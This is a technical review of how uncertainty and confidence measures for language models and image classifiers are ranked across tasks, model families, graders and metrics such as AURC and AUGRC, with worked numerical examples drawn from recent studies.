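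CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of the main answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. The dissimilarity is 0.2 here because one of the five samples disagrees with the main answer. CoCoA can also use the average entropy per token as its measure of uncertainty. Semantic density is the share of the samples' total probability that belongs to samples close in meaning to the main answer.

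The model can also judge its own answer, either by stating its confidence or through P(True), the probability it gives to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is true. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. It is trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it can pick up quirks of their dataset.

### Missing knowledge, several answers and ambiguity

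Goloburda, Nakov, Panov and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 uncertainty measures on 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer, so the model errs only if it lacks the knowledge. The second has several right answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out essential information, as in asking when "that building" went up, so the model should ask what the user means. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked and often rewrote them.

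The measures came from LM-Polygraph, a library that offers standard implementations, and so did the practice of scoring them by prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) presented the library's benchmark in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. One rejects answers from least to most trusted, plots the average quality of the rest and takes the area A under the curve:

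PRR = (A_measure − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

PRR is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Goloburda and colleagues stopped at 75% rejection because few systems could reject more. The table gives PRR averaged over five models, with ranks among the 16 measures in brackets. The third column mixes single-answer questions with ambiguous ones, and the last mixes all three kinds.

| Measure | Single answer | Several answers | With ambiguity | All three |
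|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 (1) | 0.392 (11) | 0.427 (8) | 0.379 (10) |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 (2) | 0.262 (16) | 0.422 (10) | 0.319 (15) |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 (3) | 0.413 (7) | 0.453 (1) | 0.400 (6) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 (6) | 0.429 (1) | 0.444 (4) | 0.425 (2) |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 (7) | 0.425 (2) | 0.439 (5) | 0.426 (1) |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 (8) | 0.417 (5) | 0.438 (6) | 0.415 (3) |
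| Graph eigenvalues | 0.580 (8) | 0.420 (4) | 0.427 (8) | 0.392 (7) |
| Graph degree | 0.555 (13) | 0.394 (9) | 0.372 (14) | 0.336 (13) |
| Number of meanings | 0.448 (16) | 0.302 (15) | 0.336 (16) | 0.308 (16) |

Every measure does worse in the last three columns than in the first. Between the first column and the last, 79 pairs of measures keep their order, 38 swap and three are tied. Of the swaps, 22 involve semantic density or stated confidence. Among the other 14 measures, 72 pairs keep their order and 16 swap, so the ranking is steadier than it looks from the change at the top.

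Of the two measures that fall, stated confidence is the worse choice. An operator who picked semantic density for its first place on single-answer questions would have a regret of 0.047 on the full mix, because the top ten measures are that close together. Picking stated confidence would give a regret of 0.107 on the mix and 0.167 on questions with several answers.

A knowledgeable model looks unsure when a question has several valid answers. If it gives each of the two correct factions a probability of 0.5, its sequence uncertainty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If ten samples split five and five, its graph degree uncertainty is 0.5. In the Australian example, graph degree uncertainty was only 0.32, even though the model gave some weight to Sydney, so a gate using this measure would withhold the correct faction before the doubtful capital. With N equally likely answers, sequence uncertainty is ln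 N, so it grows with the number of correct answers. Two of the smaller models were partial exceptions, with 4 and 7 of the 16 measures performing slightly better on questions with several answers. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it.

Ambiguity has the opposite effect. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. Otherwise they chose one reading and answered it consistently, so both probability and agreement were high. Every such answer counts as an error, and these make up most of the errors in the mixed tests. GPT-4.1 got 28 single-answer questions and all 539 ambiguous ones wrong, so 95% of its errors in the third column come from ambiguity. The ranking in that column therefore mainly reflects how well each method detects ambiguity. A product whose users seldom ask unclear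 questions would need a test with a smaller share of them.

The models also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence scored 0.855 on single-answer questions, compared with 0.605 for semantic density, though the model made only 28 errors on those questions. Stated confidence fell to about 0.3 in the other three settings. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 0.764 to 0.076 when several answers were valid, but it was the best measure on a mix of ambiguous and single-answer questions.

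Stated confidence lost the most on average over the older models, but it lost the least on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Goloburda and colleagues could test only five measures on these two models because their token probabilities are not available. On both models, stated confidence ranked fourth of the five on single-answer questions and first on the full mix. Its score on the full mix was 0.542 for GPT-5.4, against 0.385 for the next-best measure, and 0.422 for GPT-5.6, against 0.277.

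### What changes when the model reasons first

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the task and the answering style instead of the source of uncertainty. They tested 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and 164 programming exercises (HumanEval). In one setting the models answered directly, and in the other they wrote out their reasoning first. The table gives failure AUROC in percent for two of the five models.

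| Measure | Qwen3-4B, trivia, direct | Qwen3-4B, trivia, reasoning | Llama-3.2-3B, trivia, direct | Llama-3.2-3B, trivia, reasoning | Qwen3-4B, code, direct | Llama-3.2-3B, code, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 84.7 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.3 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 47.1 | 55.1 |
| Graph degree | 75.7 | 88.2 | 83.6 | 85.6 | 48.3 | 61.4 |
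| P(True) | 85.8 | 69.5 | 48.7 | 49.3 | 63.6 | 53.0 |
| Stated confidence | 73.1 | 74.1 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 65.8 | 46.8 |

P(True) is the best of the 16 measures that Ou and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B's direct trivia answers, but it does no better than chance on Llama's answers. When Qwen3-4B reasons before answering, graph degree overtakes both P(True) and sequence probability by a wide margin. The reported uncertainty of these trivia figures is at most about 1.4 points, which is too small to explain the reversal.

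Reasoning adds many tokens whose probabilities depend on phrasing rather than on the answer. This may be why sequence probability fell ten places in the overall ranking, while semantic entropy and semantic density each rose six. All five methods designed for reasoning chains finished in the bottom group.

Graph degree and graph eigenvalues had the best averages over seven metrics and the four open models in both settings. Ou and colleagues also name these two as the best methods for ranking and coverage, and graph degree and ConU, another agreement-based method, as the best for calibration. The lead in coverage is not separate evidence from the lead in ranking, because the coverage metric, AURC, is nearly 100% minus one of the ranking metrics, the average accuracy over all rejection rates. For sequence probability on Qwen3-4B's direct trivia answers, AURC is 40.1% and the average accuracy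 is 59.9%.

Ranking the measures by calibration error gives a different order. On the same answers, P(True) has the highest failure AUROC but the third-worst calibration error, at 0.53. Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error, at 0.20, but is much worse than P(True) at ranking answers.

Some of the arithmetic results are not comparable across measures. Judging by the results of most measures, about 4% of Qwen3-4B's direct answers to GSM8K were right. By the formula in the previous section, even a perfect ordering of those answers would give an AURC of about 83%, but P(True) and stated confidence have lower AURCs, 61.5% and 68.9%. These two measures must have ranked a more accurate set of answers, perhaps because the prompt that asks for a judgment also changes the answer. Their overall ranks therefore partly reflect the accuracy of the answers being ranked.

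Agreement between samples is much less useful on code. This may be partly because two correct programs can look quite different, and the models that compare meanings learned from ordinary sentences. BSDetector, which combines agreement with the model's judgment of its answer, was the best measure when Qwen3-4B wrote code directly, at 75.7%. When the model reasoned first, BSDetector fell to 45.3% on code but led all measures on arithmetic at 93.0%. HumanEval has 164 exercises, so each code figure is uncertain by about five points. That makes most of the code rankings unclear but is too little to explain a 30-point fall. These results show the effect of changing the task to code, not of shifts within code such as a new language or an unfamiliar library.

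Implementation may also affect the rankings. Ou and colleagues report an AUROC of only 26.1% for eccentricity on Llama-3.2-3B's direct trivia answers, whereas Goloburda and colleagues found eccentricity about as good as graph degree. A reversed sign in Ou and colleagues' code would explain the discrepancy, since correcting it would raise the AUROC to 73.9%. A reversed sign would also explain why eccentricity was the only agreement measure above 50% for DeepSeek-V3's programs, where the other six were between 41% and 45%.

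### An order that depends on the model family

Graph degree ranks first overall in Ou et al. but 13th of 16 on single-answer questions in Goloburda et al. Grouping the results by model removes part of this contradiction. The table compares graph degree with sequence probability on direct answers to factual questions, using AUROC in percent for Ou et al. and PRR for Goloburda et al.

| Model | Metric | Graph degree | Sequence probability |
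|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AUROC | 81.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AUROC | 83.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRR | 0.639 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | PRR | 0.757 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AUROC | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | AUROC | 75.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | PRR | 0.424 | 0.539 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PRR | 0.486 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4.1 | PRR | 0.468 | 0.495 |

Graph degree wins on all four Llama models, and sequence probability wins on four of the other five. Half of the models behind the overall ranking of Ou and colleagues are Llama models, which makes agreement more likely. The pattern appears in two studies with different questions and prompts, so it is unlikely to come from one dataset. But nine models is a small sample, and neither study tested why the families differ. For someone running a Llama model, results from another Llama model still seem a better guide than an average over families.

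Semantic entropy is the steadier choice if the kind of question is unknown. In tests by Goloburda and colleagues, its average PRR was within 0.01 of the best in the three harder settings and 0.055 below the best on single-answer questions.

### Do probes keep their lead on another dataset?

Transfer across tasks is harder for probes than for the other measures, because a probe trained on one dataset may rely on cues that another lacks. For example, if wrong answers tend to be longer, an ordinary binary probe can learn length instead of correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word fits. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, which gives four balanced classes, so neither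 the answer's length nor the added word is enough on its own to reveal the label.

Both kinds of probe were trained on TriviaQA and tested without retraining on PopQA (whose questions are about obscure people and things) and HaluEval. The table gives failure AUROC for the binary probe. For the four-class probe, it gives an equivalent AUROC, which measures how well the probe distinguishes fitting words from unfitting ones.

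| Model | Test data | Binary probe | Four-class probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

The probe that does better on TriviaQA does worse in five of the six transfers. Choosing the binary probe for Gemma because it leads by 0.01 on TriviaQA would mean a regret of 0.09 on HaluEval and 0.11 on PopQA. The probes also take their activations from different positions in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

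The ranking of probe types also changed between datasets. With four-class labels, small neural networks beat linear probes on TriviaQA for all three models. But for Qwen on PopQA, the simplest linear probe, which uses only the difference between the class averages, scored 0.672 against the network's 0.573. The same linear probe had scored close to chance on the TriviaQA validation data, at 0.541. A test on one dataset can also understate how much compressing the activations hurts performance on another. With 32 directions instead of 2,304, the Gemma probe kept 82% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 86% on HaluEval, but only 26% on PopQA.

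Other studies show that transfer depends heavily on what changes:

- **From one kind of falsehood to another.** In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on their own data. One trained on a special kind of lie, called expectation-inverted lying, scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it mostly trusted the false ones more. Training on all the kinds together restored high scores on all of them.
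- **From one task to another.** Probes trained on RAGTruth, a set of hallucinations in answers, summaries and other text, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval questions in *Grounding Probes* (2026), but only 0.64 to 0.70 on HaluEval summaries. Summaries were part of the training data, so sharing a task name was not enough. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes generally fail on new tasks.
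- **From one dataset to another and back.** In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector trained on PsiloQA scored 0.744 on RAGTruth, while the reverse direction gave 0.634. PsiloQA has fewer examples but more marked errors. The two test sets also differ in difficulty, which may account for part of the gap.

Probes can get worse on new data and still keep their order. *TriLens* (2026) compares three probe methods by training each on one of four benchmarks and testing it on all four. On the benchmarks they were trained on, TriLens averaged 0.907, ICR Probe 0.825 and SAPLMA 0.778. On the others, the averages fell to 0.848, 0.738 and 0.678, in the same order. TriLens is the paper's own method, but its 0.11 lead over ICR Probe on unfamiliar benchmarks is too large to dismiss as tuning.

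Two experiments on transfer between language models tested different things and got different results. In a pilot test for *CHORD* (2026), three trained detectors dropped to near chance when applied to the activations of another model of similar size, where the same position in the vector can mean something else. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) kept each probe on its own model, fed that model text written by other models, and reports losses of typically only 0.02 to 0.04. An operator can therefore reuse a probe to check another model's text, but probably needs to retrain it after replacing the model it is attached to.

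### How grading can reorder the measures

All these rankings depend on a person or program judging which answers are correct. One common method compares each answer with a reference text, but it tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are correct. Sequence probability also tends to fall as answers get longer, so this grading credits it with detecting errors in answers that are actually correct.

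Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with 40 correct in each group. Measure A uses only length and assigns higher confidence to short answers, so its true failure AUROC is 0.5. Measure B ignores length and has a true failure AUROC of 0.7. Suppose also that a grader wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers.

| | True labels | Biased grader |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers marked right | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
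| Long answers marked right | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| AUROC of measure A | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| AUROC of measure B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A gains because two thirds of the answers marked right are short, compared with a quarter of those marked wrong. B loses because half of the answers now marked wrong are really right, and B does not separate them from the answers marked right. A, the useless measure, now ranks above B, the useful one, although the answers and their scores are the same as before.

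To guard against this, Goloburda and colleagues asked for one-sentence answers, checked that lengths were similar across the three kinds of question and used GPT-5 as the grader. A human annotator checked 150 responses to each kind of question and agreed with GPT-5 on 98% for those with a single answer, 99.3% for those with several valid answers and 100% for ambiguous ones. Their rankings are therefore unlikely to result from crude text matching.

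Length can still matter under an accurate grader. Three of their measures come in versions with and without division by the number of tokens. For each, the undivided version did better on average in all four settings. This may be because longer answers make more claims. On questions with several valid answers, the grader marks a response wrong if any item is wrong, so listing more items is riskier. However, Ou and colleagues found the divided version slightly better for Llama-3.2-3B's direct trivia answers, at 60.6% against 59.7%.

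Bhandari and colleagues graded answers by approximate text matching, which marks requests for clarification as wrong. Such requests were far more common on PopQA than on TriviaQA. A probe that detects them would score higher on PopQA even if it were no better at detecting factual errors, so the reversals on that dataset are weaker evidence than those on HaluEval.

### Which queries should go to a stronger model?

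If a gate escalates query x to a stronger model, the expected benefit is

p_strong(x) − p_weak(x)

where each p is that model's chance of answering correctly. An uncertainty measure for the weaker model estimates only the second term, so it can be excellent at catching errors and still send queries that the stronger model also gets wrong.

Goloburda and colleagues did not test escalation, but their accuracy figures show how much the source of uncertainty matters. The table shows how many of Llama-3.1-8B's errors GPT-4.1 must at least be able to correct. The minimum applies when all of GPT-4.1's errors are on questions that Llama-3.1-8B also got wrong.

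| Questions | Errors by Llama-3.1-8B | Errors by GPT-4.1 | Errors corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 169 | 28 | 141 (83%) |
| Several answers | 128 | 44 | 84 (66%) |
| Ambiguous | 520 | 539 | 0 |

For ambiguous questions, the exact number is also zero, because GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification. A measure that detects ambiguity would therefore waste calls to GPT-4.1, though it would be valuable if the gate asked the user what they meant. This makes the single-answer ranking a better starting point for this kind of escalation than the ranking on the full mix. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic density ranks first on single-answer questions, while graph eigenvalues rank first on the full mix.

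Cost can also change the choice of measure. Suppose the weaker model writes one answer plus five samples to measure agreement, and the gate escalates 20% of queries to the stronger model. The gate then saves money only if an answer from the stronger model costs more than 7.5 times as much as one from the weaker model (6/0.8). For a measure that needs only the one answer, the threshold is 1.25 times (1/0.8).

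Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, reduce the sampling needed by learning to predict agreement from a single answer. They sample as few as two answers per training question and record only whether they agree. Each result is a noisy estimate of the agreement rate for its question, but the average over many questions matches the true average rate. Across nine reasoning models and five math and question-answering tasks, this method substantially improved calibration without correctness labels.

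The method still relies on agreement between answers, which can differ from correctness. Zollo and colleagues show that its calibration error for correctness is at most its error in predicting agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness. If a model is asked to name a faction in the English Civil War, knows both, and gives each half the time, its answers agree 50% of the time but are always right. More training would reduce the error in predicting agreement, but the gap of 50 percentage points would remain.

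## How far does the ranking depend on the metric and the evaluation protocol?

Two benchmarks can rank the same confidence scores differently even with the same model and data. They may differ in how they average errors over coverage levels, whether they test the scores on detecting errors or something else, or the precision with which they store the scores.

### Two averages of the same errors

Suppose a model produces ten outputs, two of them wrong, and two scores rank the outputs from most to least trusted. Score A ranks the errors 1st and 10th, and score B ranks them 4th and 5th.

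| Outputs accepted | Silent failures with A | Silent failures with B | Selective risk with A | Selective risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

B is better for a gate that accepts one to three outputs, and A is better for a gate that accepts five to nine. AURC and AUGRC each reduce the whole table to one number. If Eₖ is the number of errors among the k most trusted of N outputs,

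AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Eₖ / k

AUGRC = (1/N) Σₖ Eₖ / N

B has the better AURC (0.194 against 0.303), but A has the better AUGRC (0.11 against 0.13). A also has the better failure AUROC, because it ranks the correct output higher in eight of the 16 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong output (0.50), while B does so in six (0.375).

AURC and AUGRC rank A and B differently because they weight coverages differently. AURC averages the selective risk, Eₖ/k, while AUGRC averages Eₖ/N, which is the selective risk multiplied by the coverage k/N. At any single coverage, the two quantities therefore rank A and B the same way. The multiplication gives low coverages little weight in AUGRC, whereas in AURC an error on the most confident prediction counts as a risk of 100% at the lowest coverage.

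An error at place t adds (1/N) Σₖ₌ₜᴺ 1/k to AURC and (N − t + 1)/N² to AUGRC. With ten outputs, this gives:

| Place of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The contrast between AURC and AUGRC grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 outputs, an error in first place adds as much to AURC as 14 errors in the middle of the order, but only as much to AUGRC as two.

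An operator who already knows the coverage can compare selective risks at that coverage and needs neither AURC nor AUGRC. For an operator who knows only a range, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC. If the coverage is unknown, AURC suits a gate that may accept only a small share of outputs, such as the clearest few scans in a clinic, because it is sensitive to errors among the accepted few. AUGRC suits someone who wants to count silent failures across the whole system.

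For large test sets, Traub and colleagues derive a simple relation between AUGRC, failure AUROC and the classifier's accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This equals half the probability that the more trusted of two random outputs is wrong. (For the ten outputs it gives 0.10 and 0.12, because it omits a small-sample term.) If all the scores come from one fixed classifier, they share the same a, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as failure AUROC. The order can differ only if some methods change the classifier, and AUGRC then penalizes those methods for any errors they add.

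### How much changed in a real benchmark

Traub and colleagues recomputed the FD-Shifts results for convolutional networks with both AURC and AUGRC, using 13 confidence scores and six datasets. They ranked the scores on 500 resampled versions of each familiar test set and averaged the ranks. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

First place is much more stable than this suggests. Traub and colleagues also give ranks on the original test sets for 21 conditions, including the shifts. In 20 of them, the score that ranks first by AURC also ranks first by AUGRC, sometimes in a tie. The exception is CIFAR-100 with SVHN images added, where the leader by AURC comes second by AUGRC, with 330 silent failures per 1,000 outputs compared with 329 for the leader. For an operator who installed the top score, the choice of metric would have made almost no difference.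 It matters more to someone who can't use the top score, perhaps because it needs 50 passes per image.

Some of the largest changes in rank came from the choice of training settings rather than from the final comparison. Traub and colleagues used each metric to choose some of the training settings on validation data. On BREEDS, the entropy of a network trained with Deep Gamblers ranks seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When both rankings use the settings chosen with AUGRC, it ranks first by AURC and still second by AUGRC, so most of its apparent rise came from selecting a different network.

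On CIFAR-10, the abstention score that Deep Gamblers learns during training ranks eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, and this difference does not depend on the settings. Traub and colleagues compared the score with the entropy of dropout-averaged predictions. The Deep Gamblers system was more accurate and had a better failure AUROC, but its AURC was worse because it assigned higher confidence to a handful of its 446 errors than to almost any other output. The images in those cases were ambiguous or mislabeled.

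By a rough calculation, one mislabeled image ranked as most confident in a test set of 10,000 adds about 1 per 1,000 to AURC and 0.1 per 1,000 to AUGRC. The AURC increase is almost as large as the 1.2 per 1,000 gap in FD-Shifts between the best and worst AURC scores for the convolutional network on familiar CIFAR-10 images.

### Is there a case for AURC?

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric because it applies to any confidence score and combines the classifier's accuracy with the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose how to weight the two. AUGRC also has both advantages.

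In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) come closest to a later defense of AURC. They show that AURC is an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln u, where u is the share of outputs trusted at least as much as the wrong one. An error on the least trusted output has a weight of 0, one in the middle of the trust ranking 0.69, and one in the top 1% at least 4.6. The weights average one across all outputs, so the weighting does not in itself inflate the error rate. They also prove that the usual estimate from a finite test set converges to the true value as the test set grows.

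This establishes that AURC is a well-defined quantity that a benchmark can estimate, but it doesn't resolve whether confident errors deserve such large weights, which Traub and colleagues dispute. The answer seems to depend on whether the errors are real. If an output ranked among the most confident is truly wrong, it will pass any threshold that accepts more than a few outputs, so a user may well want a metric that penalizes it heavily. If the label is wrong instead, AURC rewards whichever score happened to assign that image low confidence, much as a biased grader can reward a useless measure of uncertainty in language models. Checking the ten most confident errors by hand would usually show which case applies.

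AURC is still widely used. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary of how well a gate performs, and several other recent studies report AURC.

### Rounding, ties and pooling

Numerical precision can also reverse a ranking. As the CIFAR-10 result in the first section showed, 32-bit arithmetic can round top probabilities to exactly 1, which leaves those outputs tied. With two classes, this happens when the gap between the logits exceeds about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 37 in 64-bit.

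Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on the MSP of a vision transformer. The table shows their results for familiar images from BREEDS.

| Number format | Top probabilities rounded to 1 | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 80% | 72.7% | 11.43 |
| 32-bit | 53% | 88.9% | 4.56 |
| 64-bit | 0.4% | 94.4% | 1.89 |

The maximum logit, which needs no softmax, has an AURC of 3.49 on the same images, so the MSP ranks below it when computed with 32-bit numbers but above it with 64-bit numbers. On CIFAR-10, the same change of format moves the MSP ahead of the Mahalanobis score. If a paper introduces a new score and computes the softmax baseline in 32 bits, the improvement it reports may come partly from rounding.

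The convolutional network was less confident, and its failure AUROC on BREEDS was 92.2% with either format. Checking therefore matters most for papers that compare scores on transformers. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before softmax.

A second problem is that AURC depends on how the software orders outputs with tied scores. Suppose a useless score gives all ten outputs in the earlier example the same value, and the software keeps them in the order of the data file. If the two errors come last in the file, AURC is 0.03, and if they come first, it is 0.49. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each group of ties, which gives 0.20 here.

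Five-fold cross-validation trains five models and tests each on a different fifth of the data. Researchers can then average the five AURCs or pool all the outputs and compute one. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that the two results can differ appreciably, because each model has its own temperature and the confidences are not on a common scale.

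Pooling outputs from several models can worsen AURC even when each model ranks its own outputs perfectly. Suppose one model assigns confidence 0.9 to a correct output and 0.8 to a wrong one, while another assigns 0.7 to a correct output and 0.6 to a wrong one. Each model has an AURC of 0.25, the best possible for its two outputs. When the outputs are pooled, the first model's error ranks above the second model's correct output, so AURC is 0.33 instead of the 0.21 that a perfect order would give. For an operator who will install one model, the average of the per-model scores is therefore more relevant than the pooled score.

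### Errors or unfamiliar inputs?

Benchmark designers also have to choose what a score should detect. Jaeger and colleagues object that many papers on OOD detection say their main purpose is to detect a classifier's errors, but then test scores against labels that only mark each input as familiar or unfamiliar. This rewards a score for flagging unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right and for not flagging familiar inputs that it gets wrong.

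Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 sharp photographs right and 70 of 100 blurred ones. One score detects blur perfectly but contains no other information. Another detects the classifier's errors perfectly and is related to blur only because errors are more common on blurred photographs.

| | OOD AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect blur detector | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Perfect error detector | 0.60 | 1.00 |

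Each score is perfect for one target and mediocre for the other. If a gate uses the blur detector to withhold 100 outputs, it sends 70 correct outputs to review and misses 10 of the 40 errors. The error detector would catch all 40 errors with 40 reviews.

Familiarity is also hard to define under covariate shift. The evaluator has to decide how much blur makes a photograph unfamiliar, and that choice affects the labels and possibly the ranking. It does not affect whether the classifier was right. Jaeger and colleagues accept the familiarity label for tasks such as anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to evaluate.

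### How far rankings agree between tasks

The toy example is extreme, but real methods also change rank when the task changes. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all built on ResNet-50. They trained each method five times and tested it on a range of tasks. For the OOD task, they mixed ordinary ImageNet images with images corrupted at severity 2 out of 5.

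The table shows how the methods' results correlate between pairs of measures, with the signs of the results set so that higher is better. A rank correlation of 1 means both measures put the methods in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. "Human doubt" is how well a score matches the disagreement among people who labeled the same image.

| Pair of measures | Correlation of results | Correlation of ranks |
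|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC and human doubt | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Failure AUROC and Brier score | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Failure AUROC and AURC | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Failure AUROC and calibration error | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Failure AUROC and OOD AUROC | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| OOD AUROC and calibration error | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| AURC and accuracy | 0.82 | 0.91 |

A method's rank at detecting corrupted images barely predicts its rank at catching errors. The Mahalanobis score ranked first of 18 methods at detecting corruption and last at catching errors. It was also the only method tuned on corruptions of severity 2. It fell to third at severity 3 and 17th at severity 4, so its lead depended on being tested at the severity it was tuned on.

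AURC correlates much more strongly with accuracy than with failure AUROC. Two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of them, ranked first and second by failure AUROC. By AURC they ranked 11th and 13th, because their classifiers made more mistakes. An operator whose classifier is fixed can't use these methods' scores, since they come with a different classifier. If the operator can replace the classifier, a method that leads by AURC, such as a deep ensemble, would be a better choice.

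Researchers have tried to remove the effect of accuracy from AURC, but their corrections give different rankings. The excess AURC subtracts the AURC that the same classifier would have with a perfect ordering. PostNet, one of the two evidential methods, ranks ninth by this measure but second by another that also adjusts for accuracy. Traub and colleagues explain that the excess AURC still depends on accuracy, whereas the same subtraction from AUGRC leaves only (1 − failure AUROC), which measures the quality of the ordering, times the known factor a(1 − a), where a is accuracy.

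These correlations need some caution because they rest on fewer independent methods than it seems. Many of the methods predict a distribution that Mucsányi and colleagues could turn into a score in up to 14 ways, and the correlations count each version separately. Apart from the two evidential methods, most methods were also within 0.014 of the plain network's failure AUROC, so small differences could reorder much of the ranking. The low correlation with OOD detection is harder to dismiss, because the Mahalanobis score moves from one end of the ranking to the other.

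Changing the dataset altered the rankings about as much as changing the task did. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with the ImageNet results was below 0.5 for nine of 13 tasks.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

A related problem arises when researchers rank whole models by calibration. If two language models claim 100% confidence in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are 0.1 and 0.4. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that this comparison is unfair because the models express confidence in exactly the same way and differ only in accuracy. Their framework, ACE, repeats the comparison in three ways that control for accuracy:

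- **Matching outcomes.** It keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Reweighting.** It keeps all questions but gives the more accurate model's errors more weight, until its weighted accuracy equals that of the other model.
- **Sharing answers.** Both models judge the same pool of answers, which contains one from each.

Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models that reason at length with versions that reason less or not at all. They used eight pairs of models, five datasets, three ways of obtaining confidence (stated confidence, P(True) and agreement between samples), two metrics (calibration error and the Brier score) and three ways to control for accuracy, for a total of 720 comparisons.

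Controlling for accuracy reversed the original order in 265 of the comparisons (37%). The rate was as high as 53% in individual settings that compared models of different sizes, and 65% in those that compared different amounts of reasoning. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 reversals held in at least 95% of the resamples. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points.

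On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B answers 72% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answers 41%. Based on the confidence each model states, the larger model looks better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.21 against 0.33. Reweighting the larger model's results to 41% accuracy raises its error to 0.40, and the smaller model then looks better calibrated.

If model A is more accurate than model B, reweighting multiplies the weight of each of A's correct answers by a_B/a_A and the weight of each of its wrong answers by (1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A), where a_A and a_B are the two models' accuracies. To test how this affects a model that needs no correction, suppose A has 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, while B has 80% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time.

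| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence | 90% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Calibration error with A reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident by 20 points, yet B ranks above A after reweighting. This reversal is an artifact of the reweighting, which lowers A's accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 90%.

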